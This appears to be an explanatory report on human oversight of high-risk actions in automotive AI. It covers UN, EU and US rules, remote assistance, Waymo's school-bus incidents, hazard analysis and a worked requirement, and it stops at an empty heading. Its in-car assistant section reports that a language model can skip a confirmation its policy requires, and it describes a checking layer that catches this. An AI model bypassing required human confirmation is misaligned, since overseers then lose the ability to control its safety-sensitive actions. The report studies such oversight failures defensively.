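# Human oversight of high-risk actions in automotive AI: specifying and verifying it across suppliers, software updates and exceptions

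## Who oversees a vehicle's AI, and which rules apply

Automotive AI is software that steers, brakes and plans for a vehicle, either alone or alongside a driver. Human oversight means that a named person can approve, refuse, correct or stop the vehicle's actions, and has the information and time to do so. Oversight matters most for high-risk actions, which could injure someone or break a traffic rule that protects people if the vehicle takes them wrongly. Carmakers and robotaxi companies arrange oversight in several ways, which differ in who is driving, who is responsible for the driving and which law applies.

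Suppose a driverless car in an American city has stopped behind a school bus. If the bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, state law forbids passing, because children may be crossing. If the bus has broken down with its lights off, the car may go around it, and should, because the bus is blocking the lane. The camera image doesn't clearly show which is the case, so a person or an automated system has to decide whether the car proceeds. Robotaxis in Austin, Texas, have already driven past stopped school buses.

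### Who is driving and who only advises

The roles depend on who performs the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time work of driving. This includes steering, braking, watching the road and choosing manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. A driver assistance system does part of this task while a human driver remains responsible and must supervise it. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together perform the whole task within stated conditions, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. These conditions are called its operational design domain.

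| Person | Who performs the driving task | Who answers for the driving | At the school bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver, in the driver's seat | The driver, with assistance | The driver | Must notice the lights and hold the car back |
| Fallback user, in the vehicle | The ADS, until the user takes over | The company behind the ADS, then the user after takeover | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
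| On-board operator, in the vehicle | The ADS | The company behind the ADS | May confirm or refuse the pass while the car stands still |
| Remote assistant, elsewhere | The ADS | The company behind the ADS | Looks at the video and answers a question about it |
| Remote driver, elsewhere | The remote driver | The remote driver, where the law permits remote driving | Decides, then steers the car past or waits |

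The third column is only a starting point. Technical vehicle rules determine who performs the task and what the manufacturer must prove, while fines and compensation depend on national or state law, which varies. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. It also wants regulators to harmonise the role of the fallback user.

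Engineers usually describe these arrangements by the levels in J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN commission whose forum writes vehicle rules for much of the world, places sustained help with both steering and speed at level 2, and help with only one of them at level 1. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS). Level 3 needs a fallback user, a person in the vehicle who need not supervise the ADS but must take over driving when it asks. Level 4 needs no fallback user inside its operational design domain, and level 5 has no such limits on where it can drive. The levels determine little else about oversight. They apply to features rather than whole cars, so one vehicle can offer level 2 on city streets and level 3 on a motorway. A level 4 robotaxi may or may not have a remote assistant.

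If a level 2 system starts manoeuvres by itself, the manufacturer must design it to follow national traffic rules. UNECE accepts that full compliance may be unachievable because these rules are complex and differ between countries, and it relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. In the school bus example, the driver is therefore the safeguard. UNECE also expects drivers to supervise less as systems improve, and concedes that driver monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is wandering. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that in March 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed two fatal crashes on drivers who relied too heavily on level 2 systems.

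EU law adds a role that the SAE levels lack. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an on-board operator, who sits in a driverless vehicle without driving it. This person may activate or deactivate the ADS, request a safe stop, change the route or help passengers. The operator may also confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is at a standstill, which is the power that matters at the school bus. After a safe stop, the operator may request that the vehicle move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. A "remote intervention operator" may do all this from outside the vehicle if it is safe to do so, but may not drive it either.

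Both EU roles exist only "where applicable to the ADS safety concept". A manufacturer can therefore propose a vehicle in which no human approves anything, and the approval authority must then judge whether that design is safe.

Remote roles cause the most confusion. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to an ADS that continues to drive the vehicle, while in remote driving, a person outside the vehicle controls its motion directly. The new UN rules on ADS do not yet distinguish the two. According to a proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle-rule documents, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one, remote termination. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises four categories that the United Kingdom suggested in October 2026: remote assistance, remote driving, remote termination and remote fleet management. Remote termination disables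 ADS features until someone rescinds the order, and remote fleet management consists of observation.

A practical test is who performs the driving task while the car moves past the bus. If a remote worker draws a path on a screen, the worker is assisting if the ADS checks that path for pedestrians and can reject it. If the car follows the path regardless of what is in the way, the worker is driving, even if their job title suggests otherwise.

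### Approving, watching and reviewing

Oversight also differs in when the person acts. When approval is required beforehand, the car waits until someone confirms the action. When a person supervises an action already under way, they have to notice a fault and correct it, as a driver does by overriding the assistance through braking or steering. When review happens afterwards, an analyst studies the record of what the car did.

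The time available for a decision limits which of these forms of oversight can work. The European Commission's 2022 text separates operational functions, which run over milliseconds and include braking for an emerging hazard, from tactical functions, which run over seconds and include overtaking. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removed the time scales from those definitions but kept the division, and it lists deciding whether to overtake a vehicle among the tactical functions. No one can approve emergency braking in advance. Even tactical decisions leave little time for approval in moving traffic. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so it travels about 28 metres during a two-second approval.

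Passing the school bus is among the driving decisions best suited to prior human approval. The choice is tactical, the car has already stopped, and waiting mainly just blocks a lane. But the approval covers only the decision to pass. If a child steps out from in front of the bus one second after the remote assistant has confirmed, the ADS must brake by itself, because an answer from a remote centre would arrive too late. The ADS must therefore still be required to detect the child, even when a human has to approve the pass.

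Review works on a longer timescale. In-service monitoring is the collection and analysis of data from vehicles on the road to check that they are as safe as claimed. It can lead a company to change its software or its instructions to assistants before a vehicle next encounters a bus, but it cannot stop the pass it records. A specification that names "human review" as the safeguard for a high-risk action should therefore state when the review happens, because reviewing actions afterwards lets a company oversee its fleet but leaves each action without oversight at the time.

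### Where the system ends

Several organisations stand behind the answer at the school bus:

- A component supplier made the camera that has to pick out the stop arm.
- The ADS developer wrote the software that detects the doubt and sends the query.
- The vehicle manufacturer built the brakes and steering, and in Europe normally applies for the approval.
- A network provider carries the video.
- A remote centre employs the person who looks at it.
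- The fleet operator chooses the streets and hours of service.
- An authority approved the vehicle or let it onto the road, and can restrict it.

One company may hold several of these positions. A robotaxi firm often develops the ADS, runs the fleet and owns the remote centre, but buys the cars from another company.

The boundary is more useful if it includes every party whose failure could change or delay the answer. A boundary around the car alone would leave out the video link and the assistant, though a fault in either can make the answer wrong or late. The authority stays outside because it takes no part in the decision, but it sets the conditions and receives the reports.

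The EU form on which a manufacturer describes its ADS already covers off-board infrastructure, operational measures, the conditions that trigger a request to an operator, and protection against unauthorised interventions. The 2022 regulation calls the fleet operator a "transport service operator" but has no term for the network provider. The UK's October paper suggests that negotiators may need to add requirements to the UN rules for how an ADS performs when expected remote support does not come.

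### What each rule covers

In Europe and many other places, an authority must certify that a vehicle type or system meets the rules before the vehicle can be sold, a process called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. This difference determines whether anyone outside the company examines the oversight arrangement before the car reaches the road.

UN Regulation 171 covers level 2 driver assistance and has been in force since 22 September 2024. It requires the system to monitor the driver's engagement, warn a driver who disengages, and bring the vehicle to a complete stop if the driver doesn't respond to the warnings. The European Commission notes in a later amending text that, in the EU, the regulation applies only to vehicles fitted with such a system. Because the driver stays responsible throughout, the regulation doesn't address oversight of cars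 without a driver.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function in which the car drives itself in its lane and a fallback user must respond to a request to take over. The system may operate only on motorway-type roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so a school bus letting children off is outside its operating domain. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UNECE's working party on automated vehicles adopted further amendments in September 2026, including one on activating the system across several territories.

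UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which UNECE's vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026, cover ADS in general, with or without a fallback user. They have the same technical content, but Regulation 185 leads to type approvals that other countries recognise, while the Global Technical Regulation gives governments a text to adopt into their own law. According to Japan's delegate, whose explanation appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on in-service monitoring and two kinds of evidence from the manufacturer, a safety management system and a safety case. A safety management system is the organisation's processes for finding, controlling and reviewing safety risks over a product's life. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

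Regulation 185 is not yet binding. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it would enter into force in about a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, still describes it as a draft. It will be adopted and enter into force only if no more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. Work on amendments has already begun, and the negotiators' timetable on GlobalAutoRegs schedules the final drafts for January 2029 at the latest. A company that specifies remote assistance now has to write its own definitions and expect to revise them.

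EU Regulation 2022/1426 is the rule closest to the example of the driverless car at the school bus, though American school-bus law does not apply in the EU. It covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, as robotaxis do, on a fixed route between hubs, or in automated valet parking. Vehicles are approved under a small-series scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The March 2026 amendment lifts that limit only for valet parking, where the manufacturer also remains solely responsible for compliance, whichever third parties run the service. Member states can still regulate how driverless vehicles circulate and how operators run them, so EU approval alone does not entitle a robotaxi to operate in a city.

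The United States has no approval step. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards, collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order recalls. In May 2026, it opened an evaluation of the developer Avride after crashes in Texas. The states write the traffic laws and decide who may test or operate on their roads. Global Technical Regulation 26 does not change any of this for now. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is expected to start its own process to adopt all or part of the text into national law, and must explain in writing if it cannot.

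The school bus case shows why that process may be slow. The draft global text requires an ADS to comply with traffic rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US industry's trade body, supports this as a design aim but objects to it as a federal standard. Federal standards must be objective enough for a manufacturer to certify against them, but traffic laws differ by state and often call for judgement. The objection is reasonable as a point of US law, but the car must still follow the school-bus rule, which already binds road users. Without a federal standard, enforcement falls to the states and to NHTSA through its defect powers, and both usually act after something has gone wrong.

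No federal rule yet specifies what a remote assistant must know, see or be able to do. Congress had not filled this gap by the end of June 2026, according to Covington. The SELF DRIVE Act, which would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for ADS, was still a bill, as was the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill that would require a human operator aboard any automated school bus. NHTSA had withdrawn AV STEP, its earlier proposal for a voluntary national programme. On 31 July it asked for comments, due by 31 July 2027, on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter titled "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight".

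More of the oversight comes from state permits, and California's are the best known. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, while the state's Public Utilities Commission authorises passenger services. A 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer from July 2026 when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, because there is no driver to ticket. The department proposed rewriting its permit regulations in April 2025, so a specification should cite the edition in force on the date of the permit.

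### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting its output out of habit, override it and stop it. These requirements would make a good design brief for a remote assistant's workstation, but they do not directly bind the maker of an ADS.

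The reason is Article 2(2), under which only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, Section B. Article 14 is not one of them. Section B includes the EU's two main vehicle laws, Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144. This describes the 2024 text. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a compliance file should quote Article 2(2) and Annex I from the current consolidated version.

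Article 14 can still affect vehicles through later rules. Articles 107 and 109 of the Act oblige the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain new vehicle rules on AI safety components. These include rules made under Article 11(2) of Regulation 2019/2144, which the Commission used for its driverless-vehicle regulation. The duty falls on the Commission, not on carmakers, and "take into account" is weaker than "apply". The Commission made the March 2026 amendment also under Article 11(2), some months before the duty's original start date of 2 August 2026, and the amendment's recitals do not mention the AI Act.

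The exclusion covers AI in the vehicle, but not every related AI system. If a remote centre uses software to monitor and evaluate its assistants, or to assign them queries based on their individual behaviour, that software may count as a high-risk employment system under Annex III of the Act. Article 14 would then apply in full to the software, even though it does not apply to the car they assist.

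## Deciding which actions need a human and writing the requirement

Neither EU nor US federal rules list the actions that need human approval, so the developer of a driverless vehicle has to draw up a list and defend it in the safety case. The developer starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what the vehicle can do, how each action could go wrong and who could be hurt.

### From hazards to causes

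In the school bus case, the action "proceed past the bus" can go wrong if the car passes while children are crossing, stops halfway past in the path of oncoming traffic, or waits indefinitely behind a bus that has broken down. Engineers then look for the causes of each error, and three ISO documents cover different kinds of cause.

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed camera or a software bug that delays the brakes. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injury) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal), exposure from E0 to E4 by how often the situation arises, and controllability from C0 to C3 by how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm. The combined ratings give an integrity level from A to D, or none, and developers must design and test more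 strictly at higher levels.

Passing the bus while a child crosses would rate S3, and it would rate C3 because nobody sits at the wheel and nobody can count on a small child to jump clear. The result is level C if the robotaxi meets a stopped school bus about once a month (E3) and level D if it meets one on almost every trip (E4). Having a remote assistant on duty does not justify a better controllability rating, because the rating concerns what people can do once the dangerous event has begun, and by then a remote answer comes too late.

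ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without any fault, when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. For example, low sun behind the bus may wash out its red lights, or a lorry may hide the stop arm. Engineers test the triggering conditions they know about and use simulation and road driving to find others. The European Commission's 2022 regulation makes a similar distinction, using "functional safety" for hazards caused by malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards that arise without one, such as missed detections, fog and glare.

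ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 as a specification rather than a full standard, extends this work to AI components. Engineers cannot read through a neural network to learn why it missed a stop arm, so much of the evidence must come from its training data, its tests and its behaviour on the road. For the school bus, the developer would specify which light patterns, distances and weather the data must include, and would set and justify a tolerable miss rate. Lung and Carlson (2026) report work of this kind in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* After its robotaxis repeatedly drove improperly near stopped buses in Austin, Waymo met the school district in December 2025 to review data collection on light patterns.

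None of the three documents gives a rule for choosing which actions a person should approve, and adding a person creates another source of error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, describes such an error. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading students on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the extended arms. No crash followed. The car would have broken no law by waiting for the bus to move off.

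The hazard analysis therefore needs an entry for a wrong answer from the assistant. A developer who works only from the EU definition of operational safety could miss it, because that definition mentions errors by vehicle occupants and other road users but not by remote operators.

Software changes had not removed the hazard either. Waymo says it had updated its software by 17 November 2025, and on 10 December it notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The January incident still happened a month later. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026.

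### Four tests for each action

Once the engineers have a list of hazardous actions, they can put each one through four tests:

- Severity: how badly could someone be hurt if the vehicle took the action wrongly?
- Reversibility: could the vehicle or a person undo the action before harm followed?
- Information: does a person know or understand something that the vehicle does not?
- Time: can a person look, decide and answer before the vehicle has to act?

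Whether an action needs an extra safeguard depends on how severe and how reversible the harm from an error would be. A person can be that safeguard only if they have enough information and time to act. If an error could kill and nobody has time to respond, the developer needs an automatic safeguard or has to keep the vehicle out of places where the situation arises. Specifying a human safeguard in that case would only make the design look safer than it is.

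| Action | Severity of an error | Can it be undone? | What a person may add | Time to ask? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for a child who runs out | Fatal | No | Nothing that arrives in time | No | Automatic |
| Change lanes at 100 km/h | Fatal | Sometimes, if the old gap is still open | Little | No | Automatic |
| Pass a stopped school bus, from standstill | Fatal | Only until the car reaches a child | A reading of the bus and its driver's gestures | Yes | Human approval, with automatic braking |
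| Drive off after a collision | Fatal if someone lies near the wheels | No | Whether anyone is hurt or trapped | Yes | Human approval, with automatic checks |
| Move a stopped car out of a live lane | Minor to fatal | Usually | Where the police or fire crew want it | Yes | Human request, which the ADS checks |
| Change the drop-off point | Usually minor | Yes | The passenger's wishes | Yes | No approval needed |

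The tests lead to a stricter result than EU law for driving off after a collision. The 2022 regulation forbids the ADS to resume normal operation until the vehicle has been confirmed to be in a safe state, but it accepts the system's self-checks as confirmation. Self-checks can confirm that the brakes work, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody is lying beside the car.

The information test is the easiest to pass on paper. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US Senator Edward Markey that remote specialists give the company's driverless trucks "additional human context", for example at an unusual road closure. Six other developers answered the same enquiry, and most described a similar role. But a remote assistant who sees only video from the car's cameras has less raw data than the ADS, which may also have radar, lidar and a map. The person's advantage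 then lies in interpretation, such as recognising that a bus driver is waving the car on, and the developer has to show by testing that people interpret those scenes better than the ADS. The case is stronger if the assistant has a separate source, such as a phone line to the school district's bus depot, which can confirm that a bus has broken down.

### A time budget

The time test uses the distance a moving car covers while it waits for an answer, which is its speed multiplied by the sum of the round-trip transmission delay and the review time. Waymo's reply to Markey gives a median one-way delay of 0.25 seconds for its centres abroad. If the round trip takes twice that and the person needs 5 seconds to look and respond, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) covers about 76 metres in those 5.5 seconds.

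If the answer is "wait", the car also needs room to stop. With speed v, total waiting time t and deceleration a, the distance it needs from the moment of the request is

v × t + v² / 2a

The table uses a deceleration of 4.0 m/s², the most an ADS should aim for under the EU regulation when it brings a vehicle to a safe stop in a minimal risk manoeuvre. Emergency braking can exceed this.

| Speed | Distance covered in 5.5 s | Distance needed to stop | Total |
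|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 6 km/h | 9 m | under 1 m | about 10 m |
| 27 km/h (17 mph) | 42 m | 7 m | 49 m |
| 50 km/h | 76 m | 24 m | 100 m |
| 56 km/h (35 mph) | 86 m | 31 m | 117 m |

At 50 km/h the car could stop in less than a third of the distance it would cover while waiting for advice, so it should stop before sending the request. A design that sends the request while the car is moving works only if the ADS detects both the bus and its own uncertainty from about 100 metres away, which a bend or a parked lorry can prevent.

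Collision avoidance fails the time test at any normal road speed. NTSB reports that a Waymo vehicle travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked and struck a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb. No assistant could have helped before the impact, because at 17 mph the car would have travelled 42 metres while waiting for an answer that took 5.5 seconds. Waymo told Markey that it does not design its assistance requests for real-time collision avoidance and leaves braking and evasive action to the ADS.

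A stationary car covers no distance, so a decision to move off can pass the test. But the scene still changes. A child walking at an assumed 1.4 metres a second covers nearly 8 metres in 5.5 seconds, about the width of two traffic lanes. An approval therefore needs to expire quickly, and the ADS must check the path again before it moves and while it passes.

### The tasks that EU law gives an operator

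Article 2(24) of the EU regulation reflects the same division between moving and standing vehicles. The on-board operator's tasks form a closed list:

- (a) activate, re-initialise or deactivate the ADS;
- (b) request a minimal risk manoeuvre;
- (c) confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is at standstill;
- (d) request a move from standstill at up to 6 km/h after a minimal risk manoeuvre;
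- (e) select or change the route or the stopping points;
- (f) help passengers in identified situations.

The same list applies to the remote intervention operator under Article 2(25). The European Commission left both points unchanged in its March 2026 amendment. Passing the school bus falls under task (c).

Under the list, the operator cannot drive the car and also lacks some less obvious powers. The operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes, but has no listed power to order one that it has not proposed, such as passing. The operator can confirm a proposal only while the car is stationary. If something looks wrong during the manoeuvre, the operator's main option is to request a safe stop. The 6 km/h move is also a request, which the ADS must carry out safely with whatever capability it has left.

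Several American designs would need changes to fit the EU list. Remote staff at Motional, a robotaxi developer, may approve the vehicle's proposed plan, which matches task (c), but they may also suggest a different path, which the list does not mention. The ADS could instead propose two or three manoeuvres for the operator to choose from. Tesla's practice is further from the list. As a last resort, its remote operators may take direct control of a stopped or almost stopped car and move it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph (about 3 km/h), at fixed steering angles. The company said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

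The EU regulation allows a person to drive such a vehicle manually at up to 6 km/h, for maintenance or after a minimal risk manoeuvre. That person may stand outside with a remote control, but must stay within 10 metres of the vehicle and have it in direct sight. An employee may therefore drive the vehicle by remote control from the roadside but not from an office.

### The requirement for the school bus

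A requirement such as "a human shall approve passing a school bus" is too vague, because an engineer could satisfy it by showing someone a blurred photograph and a "yes" button. The requirement needs seven fields, and local traffic law determines several of them. The Texas Transportation Code's *Passing a School Bus; Offense* requires a driver approaching from either direction to stop for a bus that is operating its visual signal to pick up or drop off a student. The driver may proceed only when the bus moves again, the bus driver signals them to proceed, or the visual signal is off.

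A driver need not stop for a school bus on a separate roadway. However, Texas DPS's *DPS Highlights School Bus Safety Efforts* (2017) explains that drivers on both sides must stop if only a left-turn lane divides the road. The street in the January incident was divided only by such a lane, so the Waymo car had to stay where it was even though it faced the bus from the opposite side.

The requirement below is written for Texas. Its time values are illustrative, and a developer would replace them with values from its own tests.

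| Field | Proceed past a stopped school bus |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The ADS has stopped short of a stationary vehicle that is or may be a school bus, on the same roadway in either direction, and its next manoeuvre would pass that vehicle. If the ADS detects flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, it waits and does not request approval. |
| Information shown | Live video of the bus's lights, stop arms and driver, and of the road around it; a replay of the previous 10 seconds; a road plan that shows any physical divider; the path that the ADS proposes; the age of the picture. |
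| Permitted answers | "Wait: signals active", "Wait: cannot tell", "Pass: signals off", "Pass: bus driver is signalling us on" or "Pass: not a school bus". |
| Time limit | After 30 seconds without an answer, the request also goes to a second assistant. A "pass" answer expires 2 seconds after the assistant sends it, and lapses at once if the ADS detects an active signal or a person near the path. |
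| Default if nobody answers | The car stays stopped and repeats the request. After 3 minutes the fleet operator sends staff. Without an answer, the car moves off only once the bus has driven away and the path is clear. |
| Who may decide | A remote assistant who has passed a test on Texas school-bus law and on this type of request. Passengers and dispatchers may not decide. |
| Record kept | The request, the video as the assistant saw it, the answer, the assistant's identity, the time of each step, the software version and what the car did next. |

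The trigger depends on what is in front of the car rather than on how uncertain the ADS is. A trigger based on uncertainty would produce fewer requests, but it would miss cases in which the ADS has high confidence in a wrong output. Triggering on what is in front of the car creates more work for the remote centre, including requests about empty buses parked at the kerb. A developer could exclude mapped bus depots if it showed that children do not board there.

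The second part of the trigger requires the assistant and the ADS to agree before the car can pass, so a person cannot release the car while its own sensors detect an active signal. This prevents one mistaken click from overriding a correct detection, but it would occasionally strand a car behind a broken-down bus with its stop arm stuck out, and staff would have to go there.

The prompt in the January incident combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that it was not a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. With a separate answer for each case, the assistant has to state a fact that a reviewer can later check against the video. The options should include "Cannot tell" so that an unsure assistant doesn't have to guess. In its preliminary account, NTSB gives no reason for the wrong reply, so better wording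 might not have prevented it.

The replay matters because a still image taken between flashes can show a dark lamp on a bus with active signals. The EU regulation requires cameras that let a remote operator assess the surroundings, but it does not specify how much of a flashing cycle the operator must see. The behaviour of other traffic should not count as a reason to pass the bus. In Austin, four other vehicles drove past the bus before the assistant replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo car.

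The EU regulation already requires the vehicle to log the request, the operator's input, the reason, the position, the software version and the time to within one second. That accuracy is coarse when the whole exchange may last five seconds, and the required log does not include the video the operator saw. Without that video, a reviewer cannot tell whether the operator answered carelessly or responded reasonably to a poor image.

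### Stopping or proceeding by default

Assistants will sometimes fail to answer, so the default decides what happens in a share of real cases. The choice depends on the chance that the signals are active and on the cost of each error. Let p be that chance, H the harm from passing wrongly and W the cost of waiting needlessly. Stopping is the better default when

p × H > (1 − p) × W

If a wrongful pass is 10,000 times as bad as a needless wait, the car should wait unless the chance of active signals is below about 1 in 10,000. An ADS that has just sent a request because it could not read the bus's signals has no basis for an estimate that low. The wait is also usually short, since a bus that is loading children soon drives off.

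If hundreds of cars stop at once, a default that would delay one street for a minute can obstruct a city. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure put out the traffic lights. On a railway crossing or in a fast motorway lane, waiting for an answer may be more dangerous than moving, so the developer has to set the default by location as well as by action. Aurora's trucks have a moving default. If nobody responds, they carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, without going ahead with the doubtful action.

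A system can end up proceeding by default without anyone having chosen that design. Waymo told Markey that its ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, and that it sometimes sends a request even when it could confidently proceed. This saves time and does little harm at a routine obstruction, but at a school bus the car could send a request, change its assessment and leave before anyone had looked. The specification must therefore state whether the vehicle has to wait for an answer or is only seeking advice, and at a school bus it must wait.

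### In-car assistants that operate vehicle functions

The four tests also apply to a language model that operates functions inside a car on spoken or written instructions. Recent studies describe such assistants as research systems, not products. In the benchmark *Automotive-ENV* (2025), the model receives a user's goal and a screenshot of the Android Automotive operating system, then chooses one interface action at a time. *From Intent to Action* (2026) covers only the step before the assistant triggers a safety-sensitive function. The model receives the command, the speaker's role and authorisation, the vehicle's state and the available tools, and must choose one of seven authorisation decisions.

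The assistant can change the cabin temperature without asking, because an error is minor and easy to undo. It should ask for confirmation before opening a rear window on a motorway, because a small child may be sitting beside it. The driver may know about the child when the software does not, and nothing is lost by waiting a few seconds. A fixed rule should prevent the assistant from switching off the headlights at night on an unlit road, since the harm could be severe and immediate and hardly anything the driver knows would make the action right. The assistant should not ask for confirmation in this case, because people sometimes confirm things by habit.

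Asking for confirmation can distract the person answering, who may also be driving. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 42 metres during a three-second glance at a confirmation screen. A spoken question is better, and the assistant should hold any request that can wait until the car has stopped. The field for who may decide also matters more than it does in a remote centre, because a child in the back seat can say "yes" as clearly as the driver. If nobody answers, doing nothing is usually safe, but a windscreen that is misting over needs the demister.

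A language model can fail to seek a confirmation that its instructions require. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) addresses this by having the model only propose actions. Separate software converts the written policy into executable rules once, then checks each proposal against those rules and the vehicle's data and returns its findings for correction before any action is taken. A second language model settles uncertain findings, so the check is not entirely rule-based. The study used a simulated driver, so its results are evidence about whether the software seeks confirmation when the policy requires it, but not about whether a real driver would understand the question and answer it correctly.

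## Checking that a driver can supervise and take over

In a car with no remote assistant, the person in the driver's seat must keep the car from wrongly passing the school bus. A supervising driver must do this unprompted, while a fallback user has to act only when the ADS issues a takeover request.

Supervising and taking over need separate tests. A supervision test has to include errors that come without a warning, because the driver's job is to notice them. A takeover test begins with a warning and measures how well someone who wasn't watching can work out what is happening and then drive. Taking the wheel four seconds after a loud alarm doesn't show that a driver would notice, without an alarm, that the car isn't slowing for a bus.

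### How UN Regulation 171 detects an inattentive driver

Under UN Regulation 171, a driver assistance system may activate only if the driver is belted in and the system can monitor the driver's engagement. The system then checks for signs of disengagement, which are hands off the steering wheel and eyes directed away from the areas that matter for driving. A camera tracks the driver's gaze, or head position if it cannot detect the eyes. The manufacturer defines the relevant areas, but looking at the instrument panel does not count as watching the road.

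The original text sets the latest time for each response at speeds above 10 km/h. The times in the right-hand column apply when the system confirms that the driver is watching the road, which lets it delay the first hands-on request by up to five seconds.

| Latest time after disengagement begins | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel, eyes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Request to look at the road | |
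| 8 s | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | |
| 10 s | | Request to hold the wheel |
| 13 s | Order to take control at once | |
| 18 s | The car begins a safe stop | |
| 20 s | | Stronger request, with sound or vibration |
| 30 s | | The car begins a safe stop |

A manufacturer may warn earlier or skip stages. With the longest delays allowed, a driver who looks down at 50 km/h travels 69 metres before the first request and 250 metres before the car begins to stop. The stop can help when a driver has fainted or fallen asleep, but it comes far too late for a school bus 50 metres ahead.

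A car that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane, if that is safe, when it makes such a stop on a highway. If the car makes more than one such stop in a trip, the manufacturer must ensure that the system stays blocked until the next start.

A glance at the road can end the eyes-on request if it lasts long enough for the situation, with a minimum of 200 milliseconds. A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and look up for 0.2 seconds, keeping their eyes off the road 96% of the time without ever reaching the five-second limit. UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances but lets them choose the method, so a tester should try this pattern.

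### Confirmed and system-initiated manoeuvres

In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the system proposes an action, such as a lane change, and waits for the driver to confirm it. If the driver does not confirm, the car stays in its lane. Even after confirmation, the system may start the manoeuvre only if the path is clear and the reason for it still exists. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car gives notice, at least three seconds ahead where possible, and then acts unless the driver intervenes. A system-initiated lane change therefore goes ahead even if the driver is not paying attention.

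The distinction gives less protection at the school bus than it seems to. UNECE defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Pulling out around the bus from behind is a manoeuvre, but a car coming from the opposite direction, as the Waymo car was in Austin in January, can pass the bus by continuing in its lane. In that case the driver has nothing to confirm and has to notice the stop arm unprompted.

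The original version of Regulation 171 left its detailed requirements for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres blank. The 01 series of amendments was meant to fill both gaps, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). UNECE's vehicle forum later adopted a change removing references to system-initiated manoeuvres because, GlobalAutoRegs notes, the responsible task force had not yet proposed approving such manoeuvres.

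The 02 series goes further. UNECE's working party endorsed it in January 2026, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group that opposes the change. ETSC says the text permits system-initiated manoeuvres with hands off the wheel on motorways and hands on the wheel on all other roads. Norway's delegate welcomed the proposal's stricter driver monitoring but warned, according to GlobalAutoRegs, that such systems may come too close to an ADS. The working party's endorsement comes before the vehicle forum's vote, so a manufacturer has to check which series is in force before relying on the new permissions.

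The original text forbids the system to start a manoeuvre while it is warning an inattentive driver, but a driver may also look away halfway through a manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises a British proposal that would require manufacturers to describe what the system does when this happens. The gap was still under discussion in May 2026.

### The hands-off approvals of 2026

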